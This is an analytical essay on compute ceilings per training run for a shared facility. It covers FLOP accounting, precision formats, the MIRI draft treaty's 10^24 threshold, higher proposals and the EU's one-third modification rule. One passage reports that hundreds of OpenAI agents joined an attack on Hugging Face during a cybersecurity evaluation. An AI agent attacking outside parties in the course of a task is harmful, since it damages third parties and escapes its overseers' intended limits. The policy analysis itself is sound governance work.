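# Compute ceilings per training run that allow fine-tuning and science but not frontier training

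## How the size of a training job is measured

A compute ceiling limits the number of arithmetic operations a computation may use. In AI governance, that computation is usually training, which sets a model's internal numbers (its parameters) by exposing it to data. Using more parameters and more data takes more operations and tends to produce a more capable model, so several proposals for restraining frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) limit operations. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. Large training runs take so many operations that people give the total as a power of ten, such as 10^24, which is a million billion billion.

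Suppose several states or firms share a computing centre and have agreed that nobody will train a new frontier model there. An applicant asks for 500 chips for three weeks to adapt an existing language model to chemistry. The operators would like to accept or refuse the job based on its size, because they can estimate size before the work starts and nobody can predict how capable the resulting model will be.

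These ceilings are proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to frontier development. Signatories would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with lower limits for retraining older models and for work without supervision. The drafters concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in force, but developers who pass it take on extra duties and may continue training. The Act's counting rules are still relevant here because officials had to specify what goes into the total.

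### The kinds of job

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses its parameters to compute a prediction, a step called the forward pass. In training, a backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction.

Pretraining is a model's first and usually largest stage of training, on broad data that now often runs to trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task. Many fine-tuning jobs freeze the original parameters and train only a few added ones; low-rank adaptation is the best-known method. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training pushes the model towards those that scored well. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a usually stronger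 "teacher" model.

Inference means running a model without changing it. It is not training, but reinforcement learning and distillation both involve a lot of it, and most disputes about how to count training compute arise from this overlap.

### Counting from the model's design

A forward pass costs about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass costs about twice as much again. That makes six in all, and gives the standard formula:

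operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In the annex to its July guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing step sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and leaves the rest idle, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model of this type, is usually reported to have 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Six times their product is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. If an applicant entered the full parameter count for a model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token, the estimate would be ten times too large. The AI Office (2025), the Commission's enforcement arm, specified active parameters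 in its consultation draft of April 2025. The final guidelines specify total parameters but offer the formula only for dense models, where every parameter is active.

The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text but is small for ordinary lengths. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. Training mainly on texts of over 100,000 tokens would need the detailed calculation.

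Frozen parameters still require computation, because the model has to pass each token through them and the correction signal has to travel back through them to reach the added parameters. Freezing them removes only the step that computes their own updates. Erben and colleagues estimate four operations per token for each frozen parameter, instead of six. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens of chemistry, full fine-tuning takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and training a few added parameters takes about 2.8 × 10^19, only a third less. An applicant who counted only the added parameters in the formula (70 million of them, say) would declare 4.2 × 10^16 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of more than 600. An operator should check for this mistake, whether accidental or deliberate.

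### Counting from the hardware

The other way is to watch the machines:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is a speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), and is easily confused with the total number of operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip that can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. Real jobs run below the peak because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start before others finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation, the share of the peak that a job achieves, between 20% and 60% for language models.

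The common reference chip is the NVIDIA H100, which has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one chip does 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 operations in an hour, or about 1.4 × 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP). The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a well-tuned job at 50% utilisation does about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. Using those 8-bit assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24.

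| Training operations | H100-hours at 16 bits, 40% utilisation | H100-hours at 8 bits, 50% utilisation | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | about 7,000 | about 2,800 | 3 to 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 70,000 | about 28,000 | 28 to 70 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 700,000 | about 280,000 | 12 to 29 days |

The chemistry applicant's 500 chips, if they are H100s, would run for 252,000 H100-hours over three weeks. That is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, or 9 × 10^23 at 8 bits and 50%. A job that somehow ran at the full 8-bit peak would reach 1.8 × 10^24. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the operators could therefore defend counting the job as either under or over the limit. Counting every job at the 8-bit peak would be simple and avoid disputes, but a 16-bit job at 40% utilisation would then be counted as using five times as much compute as it did.

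Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest taking the geometric mean of the two. The European Commission lets developers choose their method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size hardly matter for telling a 10^22 job from a 10^24 one, but they matter a good deal for an applicant who declares 9 × 10^23 under a ceiling of 10^24, since a figure 30% higher would be 1.17 × 10^24, which is over the ceiling.

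A facility has an advantage over a regulator because it owns the chips. It can compute the expected size of a job from the design in the application, grant the matching number of chip-hours, and stop the job when they run out. If a job needs far more hours than its design implies, it is running badly or doing something the applicant left out. However, chip-hours don't show what kind of work was done, so it is hard to use them to police a rule that exempts some techniques. When two programs share a chip, operators cannot measure the utilisation of each separately. Metering a facility's chips also misses work done elsewhere, such as a closed model on another company's servers writing the training data.

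### Number formats

Computers can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but arithmetic faster, and each halving of the length roughly doubles the speed. The design formula, six times parameters times tokens, gives the same count of operations at 8 bits as at 16. But operators who calculate the count from chip hours need to know the format. If they assume 16 bits for a job that runs at 8, with the same hours and utilisation, they will record half the true number.

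Regulators must also decide whether an 8-bit operation should count for less than a 16-bit one. The European Commission treats all formats alike. Scher and colleagues would convert the run to its 16-bit equivalent, compare that with the raw total, and take whichever is higher. The natural conversion is by bit length, which is how their draft compares the capacity of chips, so an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one and a 32-bit operation counts as two. A run at lower precision would then be counted at its raw total, which is the higher figure, and a run at higher precision would be counted at more than its raw total.

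A gentler scheme gives each format a fixed weight, ideally based on experiments that train the same model in different formats and compare the results. If an 8-bit multiplication counts as 1, the weights might be 0.7 for 4 bits, 1.2 for 16, 1.3 for 32 and 1.33 for 64. The table shows the weighted size of a run of 9 × 10^23 raw operations, in units of 10^23.

| Format of the run | European Commission: all equal | Scher and colleagues: higher of 16-bit equivalent and raw total | Fixed weights |
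|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 9 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 8-bit | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 16-bit | 9 | 9 | 10.8 |
| 32-bit | 9 | 18 | 11.7 |

Against a ceiling of 10^24 (10 in the table), a 16-bit run passes under the treaty rule and fails under the weights, though the drafters of a weighted rule would presumably adjust the ceiling to match. The disagreement in the 32-bit row is more serious. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one. On that evidence, the doubling is too harsh, and equal counting or weights that rise only slightly with precision would serve the ceiling's purpose better. The doubling would hardly affect makers of frontier language models, who train at 16 bits or fewer, but it would affect a scientific group whose model needs higher precision. The treaty rule does have the advantage of being short, and it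 doesn't require anyone to rerun experiments to keep a table of weights up to date.

A rule that converts operations between number formats can greatly understate the size of a job that uses a very coarse format. BitNet, for example, replaces most multiplications with operations on single bits. Based on the energy that each operation uses, Erben and colleagues calculate that the six in the formula might fall to 0.16, which would shrink a job on paper by a factor of 38. But energy use is not a count of operations, and they recommend counting the operations that the chips perform. A limit on "floating-point" operations could also leave out integer arithmetic. Heim and Koessler write "operations" so that the limit covers both, and a facility would do well to use the same wording.

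### Which operations count

In its guidelines, the European Commission generally asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, particularly compute that feeds directly into parameter updates. If a developer uses a model to generate training data and keeps that data private, the forward passes count, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines are not legally binding, but Commission officials will base enforcement on them.

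The list of what developers may leave out is longer. It covers evaluation and safety testing, synthetic data that anyone can download, training the teacher model in distillation, and training the reward models that grade outputs in some reinforcement learning. It also covers recomputation, in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight, so a facility's records can exceed a developer's declared figure by a third even when the developer has reported honestly.

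The exemption for public data is reasonable because a developer often cannot tell whether text from the internet came from a model. It also means that the compute used to generate a synthetic dataset no longer counts toward the total once the dataset is published.

The measured size of a reinforcement learning run can depend heavily on whether the compute used to generate text is counted. Suppose a model writes ten attempts at each problem and trains on one. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so for every token trained on, the run uses 20 operations per parameter for generation and 6 for training. Counting only the training would leave out more than three quarters of the work. The ratio can be much higher. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 ×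 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of about 540 to one.

The Commission's annex does not mention text that a model writes during reinforcement learning, but the general rule and the rule on private synthetic data both seem to cover it. Erben and colleagues explicitly include anything that depends on the current state of the model in training, such as self-play. They would exclude generated data that other developers could reuse, though they note that the Act itself lists synthetic data generation among the things to include.

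The Commission's rule and the rule of Erben and colleagues can give very different totals for distillation. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes the training text for a student with 8 billion, training the student takes 48 billion operations per token and writing the text takes 800 billion. The Commission's rule counts both if the text stays private, for a total of 848 billion per token. The rule of Erben and colleagues leaves out the compute used to write reusable text, so its total is 48 billion, almost eighteen times smaller. They would count the teacher's forward passes if it supplied its word-by-word probabilities while the student trained. Whether to also count the compute used to train the teacher, or the base model in fine-tuning, is a separate dispute.

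Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the known relation between compute and capability is based on pretraining, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that other people fine-tune a released model too often for anyone to keep the figure current. This was a reasonable argument in 2024 for helping regulators choose which models to scrutinize. Counting only pretraining fails for a facility, because every request to fine-tune an existing model would count as zero compute. The claim that fine-tuning adds little is also dated. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used about 20% of its compute after pretraining.

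The official EU texts largely leave out failed runs, but a facility under a cap needs to count them. The European Commission exempts compute that helps a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments. Abandoned training runs seem to be exempt too, but their operations count if the developer starts the next run from their parameters. The AI Office's April draft was more specific, excluding prototyping, smaller test runs and the tuning of settings before the main run. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, include large searches over training settings in their definition of a training run. The EU needs a compute figure for each finished model, and a failed run doesn't produce one. A facility under a cap is limiting an activity, and it has to accept or refuse each request before anyone knows whether the run will fail.

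## The case for one fixed ceiling, set low or set high

After deciding how to count compute, a facility still has to choose a ceiling. Published proposals for an outright ban on large training runs set the limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a post by the treaty's drafters explaining their figures, estimates that a 10^24 run would cost around a million dollars. At the same prices, a 10^27 run would cost about a billion dollars. The lowest ceiling would therefore stop projects that a well-funded university could pay for, while the highest would stop only projects that a handful of companies and governments could afford.

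Supporters of low and high ceilings mostly agree on the reasons for a fixed number. Operators can know a run's size in advance but not what the model will be able to do, and MIRI warns that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A fixed number also leaves less to argue about. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so they didn't have to agree on what made a test too destructive.

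### The low ceiling

Under the MIRI draft, signatories would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Smaller runs would need advance approval unless they used less than 10^22 FLOP.

To get approval for a run, the applicant must give the treaty's technical body all the training code, access to all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. During the run, the technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

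This process requires a lot of diplomacy for a small training run. At MIRI's prices, a 10^22 FLOP run costs about ten thousand dollars. A centre with 1,000 H100s could finish one in three to seven hours, so if it did nothing else, it would need between three and eight pairs of signatures a day. It would help that the drafters would let the technical body presume approval for some kinds of work, but a facility copying these numbers would still need a much quicker procedure.

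Runs above 10^22 FLOP may also use only techniques from an approved list that the technical body maintains. The list covers nearly every part of training, including the model's architecture, the procedure for adjusting its parameters, the way it splits text into tokens, data preparation and reinforcement learning algorithms. MIRI expects inspectors to allow methods that existed before the agreement and to flag later ones. The treaty also restricts research into better training methods, so an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence that somebody had broken that rule. The list makes a fixed ceiling more meaningful, because training with 10^24 FLOP produces roughly the same ability each year if the methods don't change.

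It could delay scientific work, though. A biology group whose whole contribution is a new architecture could not test it above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had listed the architecture, even if the work had nothing to do with language. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty says that the research rules explicitly permit narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, so the body would have good reason to agree, but the group would still have to wait for its decision.

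The draft defines post-training broadly, as any training run after a model's pretraining and any training on a model that existed before the agreement. It includes old models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had released the parameters of many of them, which nobody can recall. If the definition left old models out, a developer could train one on another trillion tokens, call this continued pretraining and claim the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP.

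For a 70-billion-parameter model, 10^23 FLOP is enough for full fine-tuning on about 240 billion tokens. The chemistry job with 100 million tokens would not need approval. But at the speeds assumed earlier, an applicant who really used 500 H100s for three weeks on an existing model would use more than three times the limit, and the operators would have to refuse. The limit also rules out some of the most important post-training to date. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If a fifth of that came after pretraining, as one estimate suggests, its post-training used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the draft's limit.

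The technical body could authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. Runs under a carve-out could exceed 10^24 FLOP with supervision, or could count as approved by default between 10^22 and 10^24. Some scientific models already exceed 10^24, so the carve-outs would be important to a research facility. But they would also require somebody to judge what a model is for and whether that purpose is safe, which a fixed ceiling was meant to make unnecessary.

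Anyone who borrows the draft treaty's thresholds should leave out its presumption about intent. Signatories must assume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The treaty then allows responses up to targeted military action, though only in emergencies or after other methods have failed. The presumption would cover even an applicant who exceeded the limit because of an honest error in the estimate. It may be justified between nuclear powers that distrust each other, but a computing centre only needs to stop the job.

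### Why 10^24

MIRI starts from the fact that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The usual forecasting tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that relates pretraining compute to how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Setting a ceiling this way means calculating the prediction error for a run of a given size, then working out what a model with that error could do. The second step is harder because a lower error does not show whether a model can design a virus or run a laboratory. Researchers can link the error to scores on standard tests, but they need tests that track real-world ability, which are notoriously difficult to build.

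Scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and developers are improving both quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt, if progress on algorithms and data had stopped. But negotiators would have to choose the ceiling before the halt, when such predictions are not possible.

The drafters therefore chose a compute limit at which existing models looked harmless. Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025. They expected models trained with that much compute not to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and reported that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared harmless.

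MIRI calls this "a gamble". The drafters would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that nobody could build it by combining forbidden research with a run below 10^22 FLOP, where there is no monitoring. Hidden clusters of chips would remain a problem in either case.

A fixed ceiling is less likely to work the longer the agreement takes to negotiate. MIRI imagines the agreement taking one to two years to come into effect, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. On that estimate, a 10^24 run at the start of the agreement might match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 at the time of writing. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 4 and 5 × 10^24, are in that range, so a ceiling that seems to exclude the near-frontier models of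 2025 would in practice allow equally capable ones.

The last argument is about whether it is worse to set the ceiling too low or too high. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The analogy is persuasive if there is a cliff, but someone who doubts that, or thinks it is far away, will want to know what braking would sacrifice. MIRI accepts that too low a ceiling would waste a huge amount of value.

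If nobody knows where the danger starts, that supports a ceiling of 10^23 or 10^22 as much as one of 10^24. The evidence for 10^24 in particular is that developers have trained many models with about that much compute without disaster. Supporters of higher ceilings cite the same kind of evidence from bigger models.

A shared facility may not need to settle this, because its aim may be different. MIRI distinguishes between preventing superintelligence and preventing any advance beyond the current frontier. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and its thresholds are below the frontier only as a precaution. If a facility's members have agreed to train no new frontier models there, they have chosen the second aim and need a ceiling below the frontier, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

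### The higher ceilings

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a low ceiling before the MIRI draft did, with a ban at 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21. It was in some ways much harsher, because states would also have to ban possessing or using AI systems above the limit. That would have included OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already on the market and was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that excludes most of the arithmetic in a modern training run, which uses 16 bits or fewer.

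By 2025, Miotti was the first author of *A Narrow Path*, which sets a far higher limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, lists it as banning training above 10^27 FLOP and requiring a licence from 10^25. *A Narrow Path* also limits computing speed, requiring a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s and banning speeds above 10^19, roughly 100 and 10,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. It gives no figure for changes to existing models, but developers would need a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities.

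Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, arrives at the same limits on training. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that neural networks are unpredictable and largely impossible to explain because of how developers train them. His example is a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model. The second cap is generous, since a model with a trillion active parameters could produce about 50 million tokens a second before reaching it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that he would require licences starting at 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s.

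His ceiling is less permissive than it looks, because *Keep the Future Human* includes the base model's compute in the total for a fine-tuned model and the teacher's compute in the total for a distilled model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is already above the licensing line, so any fine-tuned version would be too, however little compute the fine-tuning used. Trials that developers discard on the basis of human judgement do not count towards the total for the model they keep.

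Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also lists a ban at 10^25 FLOP under Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper neither proposes nor argues for one. They write that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, and then describe how to enforce a pause at whatever limit governments choose. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the entry may reflect what he had in mind.

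| Proposal | Approval, licence or regulation from | Ban on training above | Rule for modifying existing models | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, draft treaty of 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | no separate limit | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | ban above 10^23 FLOP | monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none set; 10^25 FLOP cited as a trigger for scrutiny | none set | none | none set; 10^20 FLOP/s cited |
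| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | licence if capabilities increase | licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre, with licensing figures from Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | base model's compute counts towards the total | licence from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The limits in a single row can overlap. If *A Narrow Path*'s speed limit applies to a whole cluster, the largest legal cluster would need nearly eight years at 40% utilisation to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the ban on training above that size would matter mainly for runs spread over several sites. The licensing threshold matters much more, because the same cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

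### What a higher ceiling would save

The obvious benefit of a higher ceiling is that people could still train valuable models. Under the MIRI draft, everyone could keep using existing models, but those models' knowledge of science and software would become outdated, and a country whose language they handle badly could not train a strong model of its own. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, companies and research groups far behind the frontier could still train new models the size of DeepSeek-V3.

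States could start low and raise the limit later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, envisions gradual increases as signatories meet agreed conditions. This would reduce the drawbacks of starting low, provided the increases happen. Among the nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties that seem most comparable, Finke found none with specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether, so there is little precedent to follow. He also notes that even a cap below the training-run sizes developers commonly use would not by itself pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. A low ceiling would therefore give up some benefits immediately in return for a slowdown of unknown size.

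A higher ceiling also leaves fewer runs to police, because fewer people can afford to exceed it. A licensing line at 10^22 FLOP would apply to anyone with about ten thousand dollars to spend on one run, rather than the ten million or so needed to reach 10^25. Far more people can spend the smaller amount, and most of them are doing something harmless. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained above 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI counts about 30 above 10^25, but these totals don't show the difference very well.

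Large sites are also easier for inspectors to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 10,000 draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-chip site fits inside a 12-metre container.

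A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites are likely to miss, could exceed the low ceiling within a month but would need more than 30 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Exceeding the high ceiling in less than a year would take roughly 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single open-source analysis, and they warn that a determined state might hide between 10,000 and 100,000. Intelligence agencies, however, may be able to detect smaller clusters. MIRI concedes that large runs are easier to notice and that clusters of 16 H100s, where the treaty's monitoring begins, probably can't be monitored reliably, but the drafters decided not to give this much weight.

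This objection to a low ceiling is serious for a world treaty but barely applies to a shared facility. The operators know where their chips are and can meter every job, so they can enforce 10^24 about as easily as 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about chips that inspectors already monitor. A lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive, because more users are able to break the rule, but not impossible. An operator could also license a limited amount of training at a time and require developers to get new permission to continue, an idea from *Keep the Future Human*.

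A ban at 10^27 would have no effect at most facilities. An applicant would need all of a 10,000-H100 centre for three to eight years to reach it, so the operators would never refuse a job. The ceiling would also allow almost every model trained by 2025, which defeats the purpose of banning frontier training. For those who want a higher ceiling at such a facility, 10^25 is easier to defend, because it would exclude GPT-4 and its successors but allow DeepSeek-V3. The proposals that mention 10^25 use it only as a trigger for licences or scrutiny.

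The last argument for a higher ceiling is experience. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and millions of people have used models of that class without a catastrophe. If runs of that size are survivable, banning runs 500 times smaller looks excessive.

MIRI accepts the premise and says repeatedly that the frontier models of its day are not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. But it argues that the safety record covers only particular models, built with particular algorithms and data. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP two years later would produce a considerably stronger model, which the record would not cover. MIRI also doubts that anyone knows what current models can do, since evaluators often fail to draw out a model's full abilities and rarely study how models interact with one another. The reply seems right. Experience with a model is evidence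 about that model and anything weaker, so it supports continuing to use old models better than it supports training new ones at the same compute. But the same argument applies to runs of 10^24 FLOP, though with a larger margin.

### How dangerous are today's models?

The dispute is mainly about how close the best current models are to being dangerous, and how much a modest improvement could change that. If the danger begins only with runs tens or hundreds of times larger, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP might be safe for some years, and a ceiling of 10^24 would give up a great deal without making anyone safer. If current models are close, the next few improvements could make them dangerous, and a ceiling above the frontier would allow those improvements.

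When MIRI explained its thresholds, it saw signs that the frontier was close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had started saying they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. Anecdotally, AI was speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI was planning to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The drafters considered automated research especially important because, if many people had it, inspectors would struggle to verify any restriction on research.

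The evidence has become stronger since then. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its own framework. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI also said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction.

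None of this amounts to superintelligence or a catastrophe, so MIRI's narrow claim about current models could still be true. The research claim also comes from the company selling the system, but the Critical rating is harder to dismiss as marketing because it led OpenAI to restrict access to the model's full cyber abilities. Those restrictions also weaken the argument from experience. If a model has caused no disaster partly because its developer limits who can use it and for what, its record is a poor guide to what would happen without those limits.

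What Astra implies for a ban at 10^27 depends partly on how much compute its training used. If it used less than that, the ban would have allowed a model that its own developer rates at the Critical level, leaving the licensing rules between 10^25 and 10^27 as the only safeguard. If it used more, the ban would have stopped that run, though better algorithms would eventually make the same abilities possible with less than 10^27. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that a hard cap might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and that concession has looked more important since September 2026 than it did when Aguirre made it.

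The same developments also weaken the case for the low ceiling. The MIRI draft lets people keep using every model that existed before the agreement and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. That is reasonable only if those models are safe even after the extra training. Scher and colleagues themselves say that once someone has trained an AI that could cause catastrophe merely by running, governments must control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive measures than they propose. Each month of frontier development before an agreement strengthens the models that would stay in circulation. A facility applying these thresholds would refuse to let anyone train a model from scratch with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the result would probably be weaker than many models that anyone can download. It could still accept 9 × 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning on the strongest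 open model available, which may well be more dangerous.

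## The case for judging a run by the model it starts from

The MIRI draft gives every post-training run the same compute allowance, whether its base model is weak or the strongest available for download. Other rules vary the allowance with the base model, but in opposite ways. A ratio rule limits the new run's compute relative to the base model's, so people who start from a bigger model may add more. An ancestry count adds the two figures, so a bigger base model leaves less to add, and sometimes nothing.

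### Europe's one-third rule

The best-known ratio comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name. According to the Act's preamble, people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers. The Commission says they must have significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

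Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use a fixed limit instead. If the original is a model "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission chose 10^23 because it generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more compute than that and can produce language, images or video.

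The rule imposes legal duties but does not ban anything. A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but only for the modification. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modifier must also notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the new model's risks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

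Under the usual formula, training on the same examples takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who adapt large models. The European Commission wants to treat models equally whatever their size. It also expects a modification using a third of the original compute to change the model noticeably and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions, and says it may create risks the original developer could not have foreseen. The Commission cites no experiment to support the one-third figure, and it calls the rule primarily forward-looking because few modifications were that large in 2025.

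This equal treatment is incomplete, however. When someone retrains all of a model's parameters, the parameter count cancels out of the ratio, so the modifier may use up to a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For DeepSeek-V3 that is about 4.9 trillion tokens. Of two small models in the Commission's annex, one has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its allowance is 1.1 trillion. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its allowance is 12 trillion. This difference may be reasonable, since a model trained on 36 trillion tokens probably changes less with each further trillion, but it means the rule favors models trained on more tokens.

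The AI Office's April 2025 draft used fixed thresholds instead of a ratio. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), anyone who modified a model would have become a provider if the modification used more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model was in the systemic-risk class. The final text therefore raised the limit for DeepSeek-V3 more than 300-fold, from 3 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

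The draft would also have made the modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer takes somebody else's model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 would have exceeded the draft's threshold. Under the final rule, the developer would not normally become a provider at all, because the addition is only 22% of the original compute.

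It is unclear who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. The law firm Orrick (*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible for someone else's modification, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. A shared facility avoids this problem because it can hold the applicant responsible for the job.

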